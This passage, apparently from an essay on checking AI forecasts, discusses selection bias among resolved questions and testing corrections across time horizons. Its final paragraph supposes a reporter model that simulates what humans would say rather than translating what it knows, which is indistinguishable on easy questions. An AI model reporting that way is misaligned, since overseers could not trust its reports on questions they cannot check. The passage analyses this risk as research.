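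Resolved questions can be a misleading sample even when both conditions seem to hold. Suppose 100 questions ask whether various events will happen by the end of 2028, and each event has a 30% chance. After a year, ten of the events have happened, and only those ten questions have resolved. All ten answers are yes, so a correct forecast of 30% appears to be 70 points too low. Selecting questions by their deadline, rather than by whether they have an answer yet, avoids this problem. Paleka and colleagues did something close to this by using market questions that both resolved and were originally due to resolve within the same few months.

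A developer can also test the transfer on old data by fitting corrections on questions that resolved within six months and checking them on questions that took two years. Failure would be a clear warning, while success would be some evidence that the corrections work for four-year questions, though weaker evidence than a track record on such questions. Afrin and Shihab's transfers between domains often failed this kind of test.

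If people can never answer a kind of question, predictions about it can't be tested, and there are no past errors to reweight. A developer who trains a reporter on easy questions and trusts it on these is relying on how the model happens to generalise, because a direct translator and a human simulator would have identical records on the easy questions.
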